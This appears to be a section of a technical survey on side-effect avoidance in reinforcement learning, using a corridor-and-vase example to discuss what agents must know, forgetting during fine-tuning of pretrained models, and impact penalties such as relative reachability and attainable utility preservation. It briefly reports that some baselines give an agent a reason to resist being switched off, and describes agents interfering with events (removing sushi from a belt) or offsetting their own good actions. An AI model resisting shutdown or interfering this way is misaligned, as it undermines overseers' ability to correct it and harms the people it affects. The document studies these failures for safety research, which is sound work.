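To do a single task, the robot needs to know very little about its environment. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (Harwood, Faustino and Altair, 2026) proves that if every environment with $n$ states and $m$ actions is equally likely, learning the best policy for one reward function provides exactly $n \log_2 m$ bits of information about the environment. For ten states and two actions that is 10 bits, or one yes-or-no answer per state, while a full description of the environment needs 180 probabilities. In the corridor, the robot only needs to know that left is better than right at Start, which gives it no information about the vase.

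Now suppose the robot returns to Start after each delivery and can reach any place on request. It can get from each of the five places to every other, so the theorem of Richens and colleagues applies to a version of the corridor that consists only of places. The robot must have an accurate model of how it moves between them, but it still need not know anything about the vase. A value-equivalent model can also omit the vase unless the designer adds a function that depends on it.

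The table shows what the robot must know as the tasks change, assuming the robot does all the listed tasks nearly as well as possible and can place a bet or give a report without moving.

| Task | What the robot must know about the vase |
|---|---|
| Deliver as fast as possible | Nothing |
| Reach any place on request | Nothing |
| Reach Goal with the vase intact, or with it broken, on request | Which route breaks it |
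| Bet on whether turning left will break it | Whether it is more likely to break than not |
| Choose between that bet and lotteries with known odds | Roughly how likely it is to break |
| Report from any place whether it is broken | Its present condition |

The robot can pursue goals that mention the vase without representing the vase in its latent state. If it has to reach Goal with the vase intact, turning right is always a best action, because no action can succeed if the vase is already broken. If it has to reach Goal with the vase broken, turning left is always a best action. The robot could therefore store one action for each goal and record only its location in the latent state. Its knowledge of the vase would then lie in the mapping from goals to actions, and a penalty computed from predicted latent states would not reflect it. The robot has to track the vase's condition only if a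 task makes the best action depend on it, such as reporting whether the vase is broken.

### Damage that nobody can undo

Like the guarantee for the inverse-model method AC-State, the theorem assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other, so it doesn't cover a vase that nobody can mend. The either-or goals require the robot to repeat the same step many times, but once it has turned left at Start with the vase intact, it can never do so again. The best possible success rate for a goal that requires ten such turns is 0, so every agent meets the bound and we learn nothing from its choices. Lu and colleagues, Khetarpal and colleagues, and Cifuentes make the same assumption, as does Nayebi in the result for fully observed environments.

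The robot can still bet on a single trial. If turning left is certain to break the vase, the robot must bet that it will break, because the other bet can't win. But if the chance of breakage were one in ten, the best bet would be that the vase survives, just as it would be if the vase were unbreakable.

Nayebi's results for partly hidden environments can avoid this problem. The agent chooses between betting on an event and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning. If a robot prefers betting that the vase will break to a lottery with a 5 per cent chance of winning, but prefers a 15 per cent lottery to that bet, it must treat the chance of breakage as between 5 and 15 per cent. This method needs no repetition and makes no assumption about how the environment changes, so it should also work for irreversible damage. But somebody must still include bets about the vase among the tasks,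 often enough for mistakes on them to affect the average.

An agent may fail to learn about rare damage even when it is reversible. If a turn breaks a replaceable vase 1 per cent of the time, the error bound for an agent with depth 101 and a failure rate of 0.1 is about 0.015. This is larger than the probability of breakage, so the theorem doesn't rule out that the agent treats the vase as unbreakable. The bound falls below 0.01 only if the depth exceeds 221. Richens and colleagues note that agents with a limited depth or a positive failure rate need not learn such unlikely transitions.

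### Knowledge that the agent need not use

These theorems set a minimum on an agent's knowledge, and an agent may know more than its goals require. Richens and colleagues note that their method, which looks only at the agent's choices, would underestimate the knowledge of an agent that has a good model but plans badly with it.

They stress that their theorem proves only that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses it to plan. A robot could do every task in the table perfectly and still turn left when asked only to deliver as fast as possible. If the goal were only to reach Goal eventually, both routes would be certain to succeed, so a perfect agent could take either.

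Richens and colleagues see a use for the result in AI safety. Some proposals for checking an agent's plans need an accurate model of its environment, which people may be unable to build. If a capable agent's policy already contains such a model, people could extract it, and it would become more accurate as the agent became more capable. In the corridor, they could then simulate the robot's route and see that it breaks the vase. But the algorithm estimates one transition at a time by setting the agent goals about particular states, so the person running it would learn about the vase only if the description of the states included it.

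## Narrow reinforcement learning on pretrained models

The corridor robot has so far learned everything from its own deliveries. Most of today's capable agents instead start as a pretrained model, a network that has already learned from large amounts of human text, images or video. Developers then fine-tune the model, which means they continue its training on a narrower goal, often with reinforcement learning. People write about vases and film them breaking, so a pretrained model can represent a broken vase before it receives its first reward. A reward that ignores the vase does not train the model to discard this knowledge, but fine-tuning changes the weights that store it and may damage it by accident.

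Suppose a robot with a pretrained model stops mentioning the broken vase in its reports after a thousand deliveries. The knowledge may be gone from the weights. It may be dormant, so that the network still represents the shards but does not use that information in its answers or actions. Or only the robot's behaviour may have changed, and it would still answer correctly if asked about the vase.

| Test after fine-tuning | Knowledge gone | Knowledge dormant | Only behaviour changed |
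|---|---|---|---|
| Does the robot mention the vase unprompted? | No | No | No |
| Does it answer a direct question about the vase? | No | No | Yes |
| Can a probe read the vase's condition, or do a few examples restore the answers? | No | Yes | Yes |

Studies of forgetting usually test knowledge only by asking for it directly on a benchmark, so a lower score doesn't show whether the model has lost the knowledge or still has it but doesn't use it.

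### How fine-tuning damages knowledge it doesn't use

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the basic mechanism, catastrophic forgetting, as updates for new data overwriting the weights that encode the old. Each training step is

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\, \nabla L_{\text{new}}(\theta),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights, $\eta$ for the step size and $L_{\text{new}}$ for the loss on the new task. The loss on earlier tasks doesn't appear. Consider a toy network that answers a question about the vase with the sum of two weights, $s + u$, and controls the delivery with $s$ alone. Both weights start at 1, and the correct answer about the vase is 2. If deliveries go best with $s = 2$, training raises $s$, and the answer about the vase becomes 3, although no delivery contradicted the old answer.

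According to the guide, such a loss is irreversible without retraining. In the toy network, retraining on a single example about the vase would be enough to correct $u$.

Reinforcement learning adds a difficulty, because the agent's own behaviour determines which situations it trains on. *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem* (Wołczyk, Cupiał et al., 2024) studied agents that already had the skills for a late stage of a task but not for the beginning. While such an agent practises the beginning, its skills for the late stage can decay before it reaches that stage.

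In one experiment, a simulated robot arm had to hammer in a nail, push an object, pull a bolt out of a wall and push an object around a wall, in that order. The pretrained policy could do only the last two. After 100,000 steps of fine-tuning, its success at the final stage dropped to zero, although it still gave high probability to the right actions in some states. After 500,000 steps, it gave low probability to the pretrained policy's actions everywhere. It later relearned the stage with a different solution, and overall it did no better than an agent trained from scratch. This is effectively a relearning test, and it suggests that the skill was gone for practical purposes. However, the networks were far smaller than today's language models, and the agent would eventually have been rewarded for the lost skill.

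The result in the computer game NetHack is less clear. The fine-tuned agent stopped solving a puzzle level that brings no immediate reward. It may have lost the skill, or it may have kept the skill and pursued quicker rewards, and its score on that level doesn't show which.

### Penalising divergence from the starting model

A common remedy is to subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model $\pi_0$:

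$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb E_{x,\; y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[R(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathbb E_{x \sim D}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_0(\cdot \mid x)\,\big\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big],$$

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_y p(y) \ln \frac{p(y)}{q(y)}.$$

Here $x$ is a situation or a prompt, $y$ is an action or a written answer, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The KL divergence is zero when the two models give every $y$ the same probability. Some methods swap the order of the two models in the KL term. The set of inputs $D$ determines where the penalty keeps the two models similar.

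Wołczyk and colleagues compared two choices of $D$: the states that the agent currently visits (kickstarting) and stored states from pretraining (rehearsal). Kickstarting worked best in NetHack, where it doubled the previous best score for a neural network, from about 5,000 to over 10,000 points. It failed completely with the robot arm, because it also kept the agent close to the pretrained policy in the early stages, which that policy had not been trained on. With rehearsal, the arm completed all four stages 80 per cent of the time. Rehearsal also preserved the skill of solving NetHack's puzzle level, which kickstarting struggled to do because the agent didn't reach that level early in training.

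If a corridor robot always turns left, kickstarting would penalize it only for changes on the short route, so what it has learned about the Ramp could change without penalty.

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, raise the same objection to the way developers train language models. The usual penalty compares the models on prompts from the current task, while forgetting is a change on prompts from earlier ones. If $\bar D$ is the average divergence per token (a word or piece of a word) on an earlier task's prompts and the old model's answers to them, they proved that the average reward on that task changes by at most

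$$B \sqrt{\frac{H}{2}\, \bar D},$$

where $B$ is the range of the reward and $H$ the maximum length of an answer. For a reward between 0 and 1 and answers of up to 100 tokens, a divergence of 0.0002 per token limits the loss to 0.1. At 0.02 per token the limit is 1, which rules nothing out. The bound also applies to one task at a time, so a small divergence on prompts about deliveries says nothing about prompts on vases.

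Developers often no longer have the data from a model's earlier training. *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) describes a way around this. The Jupiter-N team fine-tuned Nemotron 3 Super, an open language model, on a mix of the new task's data, some of the model's original training data, which is public, and text that the unmodified model had generated. Training on the generated text can preserve the model's earlier knowledge, but only the parts that the chosen prompts elicit.

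### Does reinforcement learning forget less than imitation?

Many developers instead use supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to reproduce answers from another source. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, used each method to train dozens of copies of a 3-billion-parameter language model on mathematics, science questions or software tool use. They tested the copies on unrelated benchmarks of common sense, factual knowledge, coding and instruction following. Among copies that did equally well on the new task, those trained by reinforcement learning scored almost as well as before on these benchmarks, while the supervised ones scored much worse. The reinforcement learning had no explicit divergence penalty.

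Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the difference to where the training answers come from. Reinforcement learning samples answers from the model itself and makes the rewarded ones more likely, so the model moves towards answers it could already give. For rewards of 0 or 1, and under idealised conditions, they proved that it converges to the policy

$$\pi^\dagger = \arg\min_{\pi \in P^*} \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0),$$

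where $P^*$ is the set of policies that always earn the reward.

Suppose that a language model steers the corridor robot by writing a plan before each run. It writes "left, past the vase" with probability 0.4, plain "left" with probability 0.1 and "right" with probability 0.5. The reward is 1 for a delivery in two steps, which both left plans achieve. The policy closest to the starting model that always earns the reward keeps the ratio between these two plans, so their probabilities become 0.8 and 0.2. The vase still appears in four plans out of five, although the reward doesn't depend on it. Supervised training on demonstrations that contain only plain "left" would push the probability of that plan to 1. The divergence from the starting model is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ for the reward-trained policy and $\ln 10 \approx 2.3$ for the supervised one. Reinforcement learning keeps the mention of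 the vase here because both left plans earn the same reward, but would remove it if the reward favoured shorter plans even slightly.

Two experiments support the explanation. On the science questions, training only on the model's own correct answers caused as little forgetting as full reinforcement learning. A method that learned from both correct and wrong answers, all taken from elsewhere, caused roughly as much forgetting as supervised training. In a small digit-recognition task, the researchers could calculate the correct labels closest to the network's existing predictions. Supervised training on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning.

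The divergence on the new task's inputs predicted forgetting well, with an $R^2$ of 0.96 for the digits and 0.71 for the language models. The best predictor was $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0 \| \pi)$, but the reverse divergence, which is the one minimised in the theorem, did nearly as well on the digits, with an $R^2$ of 0.93.

They also tested whether each fine-tuned language model's internal activity still placed the same random Wikipedia paragraphs close together as the starting model's did. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the score was 0.94 after reinforcement learning and 0.56 after supervised training. Because the paragraphs had nothing to do with the reward, this comes closer than a benchmark to showing that unrewarded knowledge survives. But the score is an average over many paragraphs, so it could stay high even if the model lost one particular distinction, such as that between a vase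 and its shards.

Other results are less favourable to reinforcement learning. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2023) trained a model with 3 billion parameters on a reward that predicted human preferences. The model wrote several answers to each prompt, and training used the one with the highest reward. As the reward rose, translation and reading comprehension steadily worsened, while common-sense reasoning improved at first and then declined. Training on the model's own answers didn't prevent these losses. The best remedy the paper found was to average the weights from before and after training, $(1-\alpha)\theta_0 + \alpha\theta$, which recovered some of the old abilities but lowered the reward.

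Luo and colleagues suspected that earlier studies had used tests too familiar to the models. They trained a model for text and images on five recent tasks in turn: medical questions, navigation, mathematics, puzzles and financial charts. They also tested it on 11 other benchmarks. The table gives average percentage accuracy for a model with 4 billion parameters.

| Training | Each task, just after training on it | All five tasks, at the end | Other benchmarks |
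|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 59.5 |
| Supervised | 62.8 | 40.3 | 44.9 |
| Reinforcement learning (GSPO, a standard method) | 70.1 | 55.9 | 50.9 |
| The same, with protected weights | 69.7 | 67.3 | 64.3 |

Reinforcement learning again caused less forgetting than supervised training, but still caused a lot. A divergence penalty on the current task's prompts slowed learning and didn't reliably improve the final scores. The method in the last row marks the weights that moved most during each task and penalises later changes to them.

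Two of the other benchmarks are relevant to the vase. On a test of whether a model reports objects that aren't in the picture, accuracy fell from 87.2 to 80.8 per cent under reinforcement learning and hardly changed with protected weights. On questions about real-world scenes, it fell from 68.2 to 59.9 per cent, and to 49.4 per cent with protected weights, so a better average can hide a serious loss. These tests all use direct questions, so the results don't show whether the knowledge was gone or still there but unused. Some of the drop may not be lost knowledge, since Shenfeld and colleagues warn that a model can score worse merely because it has picked up the answer format of its new task.

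Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, looked for the cause inside the network. They identified the attention heads (components that move information between positions in the text) on which a 3-billion-parameter model's answers to chemistry questions depended, and repeated the search after fine-tuning. The model still used about 68 per cent of the original heads after reinforcement learning and 52 per cent after supervised fine-tuning. Each search selected about half of all the heads, so random selections of the same size would have overlapped by about 51 and 46 per cent respectively. The supervised model therefore kept only slightly more of the original heads than expected by chance.

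These heads serve the new task, so the overlap doesn't show whether other knowledge survived. The study does complicate the divergence-based account, because the model trained with reinforcement learning retained more of its old abilities despite a larger KL divergence from the starting model. This is compatible with Luo and colleagues' bound, which guarantees a small loss when divergence is small but doesn't imply a large loss when divergence is large.

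### Answers that change because the reward never covers them

A reward can also change what a model reports without changing its knowledge. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, trained models on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer. The prompts told the models to write "I don't know" when they could not answer, but every problem had an answer, so a refusal never received a reward. One model with 7 billion parameters refused 30 per cent of a set of unanswerable word problems before training and 8 per cent afterwards.

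In a second run from the same starting point, Shi and colleagues replaced 10 per cent of the problems with unanswerable versions and rewarded refusals on those. The refusal rate reached 85 per cent, while accuracy on school mathematics was 85 per cent instead of 90. The model could evidently learn to recognise missing information. But the second run did not use the model produced by the first, so the comparison shows how to prevent the change, not whether the first model still recognised unanswerable problems. They could have tested this by training the first model briefly on a few such problems, or by probing it.

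The refusals also spread to unanswerable factual questions, which the models refused 99 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent without the added problems. Shi and colleagues take this as a sign that the models reason about the limits of their knowledge. But all their answerable tests were mathematical, so the model may have refused most factual questions, whether or not they had answers.

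Similarly, if no reward ever depends on reporting shards, a delivery robot may stop reporting them while its latent state still records them.

### Robots built on pretrained models

A vision-language-action model is a pretrained model of images and text that developers have fine-tuned to control a robot, usually by imitating human demonstrations. *Bring Back Language to Actions* (Aissi, Sigaud and colleagues, 2026) compared one pretrained model, PaliGemma, with two robot policies built on it. The table gives percentage accuracy on general questions about images and on questions about the state of objects, and percentage success on simulated robot tasks, averaged over three sets of tasks.

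| Model | Questions about images | Questions about object states | Robot tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaliGemma | 53.8 | 44.4 | 0 |
| $\pi_0$-FAST | 9.9 | 15.5 | 80 |
| $\pi_{0.5}$ | 8.2 | 8.8 | 91 |
| Equal average of PaliGemma and $\pi_0$-FAST | 21.7 | 19.9 | 0 |
| Selective merge of PaliGemma and $\pi_{0.5}$ | 48.7 | 32.3 | 90 |

Both robot policies lost most of their ability to answer questions about object states, such as whether a vase is broken. Averaging all the weights, which had helped Lin and colleagues' language model, ruined the robot's control. The selective merge splits the difference between the original weights and the robot policy's weights into separate directions and learns how much of each to keep. Its success doesn't show that the knowledge had survived in the robot policy, because the merge restores some of the original weights.

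There are signs that some of the knowledge survived. When asked to describe a scene, $\pi_{0.5}$ produced relevant fragments such as "Kitchen pan" but no coherent sentences. The model had clearly become worse at writing answers, which would lower its scores even if it still recognised the objects. Driess, Springenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models*, found that their version of $\pi_0$-FAST followed instructions in ordinary language well, which requires it to connect an object's name with what the camera sees. A policy may thus use knowledge in its actions that it can't express in answers.

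Driess and colleagues looked for ways to protect the pretrained part of a robot-control network. When they froze it completely and trained only the new control module, the robot never succeeded on some tasks. They conclude that models pretrained on images and text don't represent enough of what robot control requires. Letting the new module's errors adjust the whole network also did harm, because that module starts with random weights and its early errors are a poor guide for changing weights that already work. A robot trained this way picked up a piece of trash when told to clear away a spoon.

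Knowledge insulation lets the control module read the pretrained part's activity but stops the control module's errors from flowing back into the pretrained part. The pretrained part instead learns from predicting the robot's actions as text-like tokens, and from ordinary images and text mixed into the training. The robot then followed instructions better, and the added images and text were particularly important for handling objects missing from the robot data. These tests measure whether knowledge reaches the robot's actions, so a robot that ignores the word "spoon" may have lost the word's meaning or may have learned to act on the image alone.

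Neither study used reinforcement learning, but the problem of random weights could also arise in reinforcement learning, because developers often attach a new value network to a pretrained model. In their only robot experiment, Shenfeld and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model to pick up a can, then tested whether it could still open and close drawers. Reinforcement learning preserved that skill better than supervised training. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) also reports that robot policies resist forgetting. This needn't conflict with the results of Aissi and colleagues, since a policy can keep its motor skills while losing its ability to answer questions.

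After fine-tuning a robot's model, the designer still has the original weights. A frozen copy of the original model could detect whether the vase is broken from the same camera images as accurately as before. It would not show what the fine-tuned model still represents, so a designer who wants to compute a penalty from the robot's own predictions has to test those predictions separately.

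## Side-effect penalties computed on a learned state

A frozen pretrained model may recognise a broken vase, but recognising it gives the robot no reason to keep a vase whole. An impact penalty supplies a reason without naming vases. It lowers the reward when the robot changes the world, or its options in it, relative to a baseline. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, write most such proposals as

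$$R(s_t) = R_{\text{spec}}(s_t) - \lambda\, d(s_t, b_t).$$

$R_{\text{spec}}$ is the reward the designer wrote down. The baseline $b_t$ is the state some default behaviour would have produced by time $t$, $d$ measures how far the real state is from $b_t$, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. The formula assumes access to the state $s_t$, but a robot with a learned encoder has only its latent state to use in its place.

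### Four measures of change

The simplest measure is a distance between states. In the corridor, it could be the number of features (place and vase) that differ. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, object that such a distance can't distinguish moving a box from wedging it permanently into a corner.

Relative reachability counts lost options instead. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues proposed it in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018). The reachability of a state $x$ from a state $s$ is

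$$\rho(s,x) = \max_\pi \mathbb E\big[\gamma^{N_\pi(s,x)}\big],$$

where $N_\pi(s,x)$ is the number of steps that policy $\pi$ takes to get from $s$ to $x$. If it never gets there, the term is zero. Without discounting, reachability is the highest probability of ever arriving. The penalty is the average loss compared with the baseline state:

$$d(s_t,b_t) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal S|}\sum_x \max\big(0,\ \rho(b_t,x) - \rho(s_t,x)\big).$$

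The robot can't leave Goal in the original corridor, so this example uses the version in which it returns to Start after each delivery. From Goal with the vase intact, it can reach nine of the ten states, all but the Hall with an intact vase. Once the vase is broken, it can reach only the five states in which the vase is broken. It has lost access to four of the ten states, so the penalty is 0.4 without discounting and 0.34 with $\gamma = 0.9$.

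Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli generalised this idea in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019). They reasoned that an agent that stays able to pursue many arbitrary goals often stays able to pursue the right one, even if its designer got the reward wrong. Attainable utility preservation (AUP) uses $n$ auxiliary rewards, and $Q_i^*$ stands for the optimal action values under the $i$-th of them. The penalty for an action is the average difference between these values for that action and for a default action:

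$$d(s,a) = \frac1n \sum_{i=1}^{n} \big| Q_i^*(s,a) - Q_i^*(s,\varnothing) \big|.$$

Here $\varnothing$ is the default action, usually doing nothing, and the agent's reward becomes $R(s,a) - \lambda\,d(s,a)$. The absolute value makes the penalty the same for gains in ability as for equal losses.

Suppose the only auxiliary reward in the original corridor is 1 for arriving at Goal with the vase intact. The robot has no action that does nothing, so let the default be turning right. At Start with an intact vase, the auxiliary value of right is $0.9^2 = 0.81$ and that of left is 0. Turning left therefore costs $0.81\lambda$ and turning right costs nothing. Everywhere else both actions have the same result and the penalty is zero. Left is now worth $0.9 - 0.81\lambda$ and right is still worth 0.81, so the robot takes the long way if

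$$\lambda > \frac{0.09}{0.81} = \frac19.$$

This auxiliary reward required its designer to think of the vase in advance. AUP can avoid that requirement by drawing a random reward for every state. Goal with an intact vase and Goal with a broken one then almost certainly get different rewards, so the penalty can reflect the breakage even though no one wrote a reward that mentions the vase.

Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, give a justification for such penalties. They assume that the agent will learn its true reward later, with probability $p$ at each step. Until then, its best policy maximises

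$$(1-p)\,\mathbb E_R[R(s)] + p\,\mathbb E_R[V_R^*(s)],$$

with a discount factor of $(1-p)\gamma$. The second term is the agent's average ability to serve whichever reward turns out to be the true one. They tested AUP in two small grid worlds by switching the agent to a new reward after ten steps. In a world with a crate that can get stuck in a corner, the AUP agent beat an ordinary agent on 78 per cent of 1,000 random rewards. In a world where the danger was bumping into a person, it won on only 49 per cent, and they couldn't explain the difference. It did far better in both worlds when the new reward penalised the side effect.

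Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, reward the agent for remaining able to do a later task in the same surroundings:

$$r_{\text{aux}}(s) = \beta\, D(s) \sum_i F(i)\, V_i^*(s), \qquad V_i^*(s) = \mathbb E\big[\gamma^{N_i(s)}\big].$$

Task $i$ is to reach a particular goal state, $N_i(s)$ is the number of steps this takes from $s$, and $F$ gives all goal states equal probability. $D(s)$ is 1 at the end of the current task and $1-\gamma$ before that, and $\beta$ is the weight. In the corridor with repeated deliveries, $V_i^*$ averages 0.68 at Goal with the vase intact and 0.42 with it broken.

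### Choosing the baseline

Amodei and colleagues pointed out that a robot penalised for any departure from the starting state would resist changes it didn't cause, including natural events and the actions of other agents. Krakovna and her co-authors found a similar fault, which they call interference, in their own future-task reward. In their test, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a person who will eat it. Tasks that involve the sushi become impossible once it is eaten, so the agent takes the dish off the belt.

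Their remedy gives credit only for tasks that would also have been possible by default. They replace $V_i^*(s)$ with

$$V_i^*(s, s') = \mathbb E\big[\gamma^{\max(N_i(s),\, N_i(s'))}\big],$$

where $s'$ is the state that the default policy would have reached by now. In a deterministic world, this reward creates the same incentives as relative reachability. In the corridor, with an intact vase as the default, the average at Goal is 0.68 if the robot kept the vase whole and 0.33 if it broke it. The difference is 0.34 before rounding, the same as the discounted relative reachability penalty.

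The table gives the average number of unwanted acts per episode in five grid worlds. The first column counts interference with the sushi, and the others count side effects: breaking a vase, pushing a box into a corner, and jamming boxes against walls while collecting two or three coins.

| Extra reward | Sushi | Vase | Box | Two coins | Three coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
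| For being able to return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, no baseline | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Out of memory |
| Future tasks with baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Out of memory |
| The same, values estimated by a network | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

The reward for returning to the start fails when the task requires an irreversible change, such as collecting a coin. Once the agent makes that change, it can no longer earn the reward and has no reason to avoid further damage.

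A baseline of doing nothing from the beginning of the run can lead to offsetting. Suppose a robot earns a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it falls. It may collect the reward and then put the vase back to avoid a penalty, because the vase would have fallen in the baseline. AUP avoids this with a stepwise baseline, in which the robot does nothing from the previous state onwards.

A stepwise baseline can fail to penalize delayed damage. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues, an agent opens the front door to go shopping, and if the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase. Once the agent is outside, the broken vase is already the default outcome, so leaving the door open adds no penalty. They therefore recommend a baseline that starts at the beginning of the run, with a task reward that covers every state in which the task stays done. Lindner and colleagues reply that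 such a reward gives the agent a reason to resist being switched off, and they regard offsetting as unsolved. They also note that doing nothing is not always safe, for example when driving a car on a motorway. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli still consider the choice of baseline "more of an art than a science".

The baseline also affects which weights work. If the corridor robot has a waiting action and AUP uses it as the default at every step, turning left incurs a penalty of $0.729\lambda$. The long way is also penalized, because each step towards an intact arrival raises the auxiliary value above what waiting would give. These penalties total $0.243\lambda$ after discounting. The robot takes the Ramp only if $\lambda$ is between 5/27 (about 0.19) and 10/3. Below that range it breaks the vase, and above it the robot never leaves Start. Lindner and colleagues warn that the useful range can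 be very small, so a designer who lowers $\lambda$ in fixed steps may jump from an idle agent to a harmful one.

### When the encoder merges intact and broken

Suppose an encoder $\phi$ maps two states $s_1$ and $s_2$ to the same latent state $z$, and the penalty is some function $g$ of latent states, $d(s,b) = g(\phi(s), \phi(b))$. Then for every baseline $b$,

$$d(s_1,b) = g(z,\phi(b)) = d(s_2,b).$$

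If $s_2$ is the baseline, the penalty for ending up in $s_1$ is $g(z,z)$, the penalty for no change, which is zero. The proof assumes nothing about $g$, so a better distance doesn't help. A larger $\lambda$ doesn't help either, since it multiplies zero.

AUP needs a further step, because its auxiliary rewards may depend on the latent state while a separate network estimates their values from the full observation. These values can differ between merged states that lead to different latent states later, but not if the merged states are bisimilar. If Bellman updates start with all auxiliary values at zero, the values are initially equal within each block of merged states. Each sweep keeps them equal, because two states in a block have the same auxiliary reward and, for each action, the same probability of moving to each block. The values are therefore also equal in the limit.

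On the four blocks of the corridor, Goal with an intact vase and Goal with a broken one are a single abstract state. The designer can't write down a reward for arriving with the vase intact. Without it AUP has no auxiliary reward left, the penalty is zero, and the robot turns left at any $\lambda$. The other measures fail in the same way:

| Penalty for the broken vase | On the ten states | On the four blocks |
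|---|---|---|
| Features that differ at Goal | 1 | 0 |
| Relative reachability at Goal, undiscounted, repeated deliveries | 0.4 | 0 |
| Future-task average lost at Goal, repeated deliveries | 0.34 | 0 |
| AUP for turning left at Start, before weighting | 0.81 | 0 |

A penalty on the blocks can still change the robot's route. Suppose the auxiliary reward is 1 for entering the Lobby, which is a block of its own. With turning right as the default, turning left incurs a penalty of $\lambda$, and any $\lambda$ above 0.09 sends the robot over the Ramp and spares the vase. This outcome is luck, because if the vase stood on the Ramp, the blocks and the penalties would be the same, and the robot would take the same route and break it. A penalty on these blocks can protect a vase in the Hall or a vase on the Ramp, but no single setting protects both.

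Amodei and colleagues noted that the choice of representation and distance could decide whether a side-effect penalty treats a spinning fan as a constant environment or one that never stops changing. According to Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, AUP and the future-task method assume that the agent's state is detailed enough to calculate the deviations, so they don't directly apply when it isn't. The assumption also matters for *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026), which adapts the AUP penalty to language-model agents. Its guarantee requires a penalty above zero for every action except the default.

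A penalty on a very detailed state can also fail. Lindner and colleagues, drawing on earlier work by Armstrong and Levinstein, describe an environment so sensitive that any movement eventually changes the weather. There, the penalty would be large for every action, and the agent would do nothing. Coarser features help, but Lindner and colleagues point out that an advanced system may revise its own features, so the designer may no longer control how coarse they are. Designers already lack this control with a learned encoder, because training sets the granularity to suit the training signal.

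Even a complete state doesn't determine which changes are bad. In another of their examples, penalizing a chemical plant for the mass of waste it releases may lead it to choose a reaction that produces a little toxic waste over one that produces a lot of oxygen.

### A penalty on one learned number

Wainwright and Eckersley introduced SafeLife, a set of games that tests for side effects, in *SafeLife 1.0* (2019). They wrote that relative reachability and AUP needed further research before anyone could use them in large, changing worlds. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli then worked on this problem for AUP.

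The games run on Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die depending on their neighbours. An agent walks around the grid and earns reward for building grey patterns in marked areas or for removing red cells. The agent can also destroy green patterns, which do not affect the reward, so they serve the same purpose as the vase. The side-effect score is the transport distance between the green cells at the end of a run and those that would have been there without the agent.

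Turner and his co-authors didn't choose an auxiliary reward by hand. Their procedure had three stages:

1. An agent acted at random for 100,000 steps, and the recorded screens trained an autoencoder, which compresses each screen to a single number and redraws the screen from it. The game's reward played no part.
2. That number became the auxiliary reward, and a network spent a million steps learning its action values.
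3. A new agent trained for 3.9 million steps on the game's reward minus the AUP penalty, with $\lambda$ rising from 0.001 to 0.1.

They compared the result with PPO, the same learning algorithm without a penalty.

| Task | Reward compared with PPO | Side effects compared with PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, few green cells | Higher | 28% |
| Build patterns, more green cells | Lower | 63% |
| Build patterns, with new cells appearing at random | 111% | 39% |
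| Remove red cells | About the same | About 75% |

An agent with a simple penalty on differences from the starting state left the green cells in better condition in the three static tasks but earned less reward. In the task with randomly appearing cells, it wandered and usually earned nothing. Another control replaced the encoder with a random projection of the screen. This helped little in the static tasks but cut side effects by 48 per cent in the task with randomly appearing cells.

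One number can protect many patterns, which is surprising because it can't encode where each green cell is. This probably works because, in the second stage, the network that learned the auxiliary values took the game's internal state as input, not the compressed number. It could therefore learn that destroying a green pattern now changes the number later, even when the states before and after the destruction are merged. Turner and colleagues suspect that destroying patterns lowers the attainable value of most rewards, so that almost any single reward would reflect the damage. They didn't examine what the number encoded.

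Four or eight auxiliary rewards worked worse than one, which was puzzling because more had been better in earlier small worlds. Larger latent spaces mostly did worse too, apparently because their rewards were harder to learn. Raising the final $\lambda$ well above 0.5 made the agent stop moving. The agents were tested in the same environments they had trained in, usually eight. Side effects increased with the number of environments, though AUP still beat PPO at every setting.

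The encoder in these experiments learned from screens that showed the green cells, so training gave it some incentive to respond to them. Turner and colleagues didn't try an encoder trained on the game's reward. With such an encoder, the auxiliary reward might not depend on any green pattern that never affects the score, in which case, by the induction above, its value wouldn't either.

Krakovna and colleagues also computed a penalty on a learned state. A network reduced the current state and the goal state to five numbers each and estimated from these how quickly the agent could get from one to the other. Its training covered many different goals, which forces it to tell states apart. The network made the penalty feasible to compute in the three-coin world, but the agent broke the vase in about one episode in eight, whereas it never did with the exact calculation.

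### Computing the penalty from a fuller state

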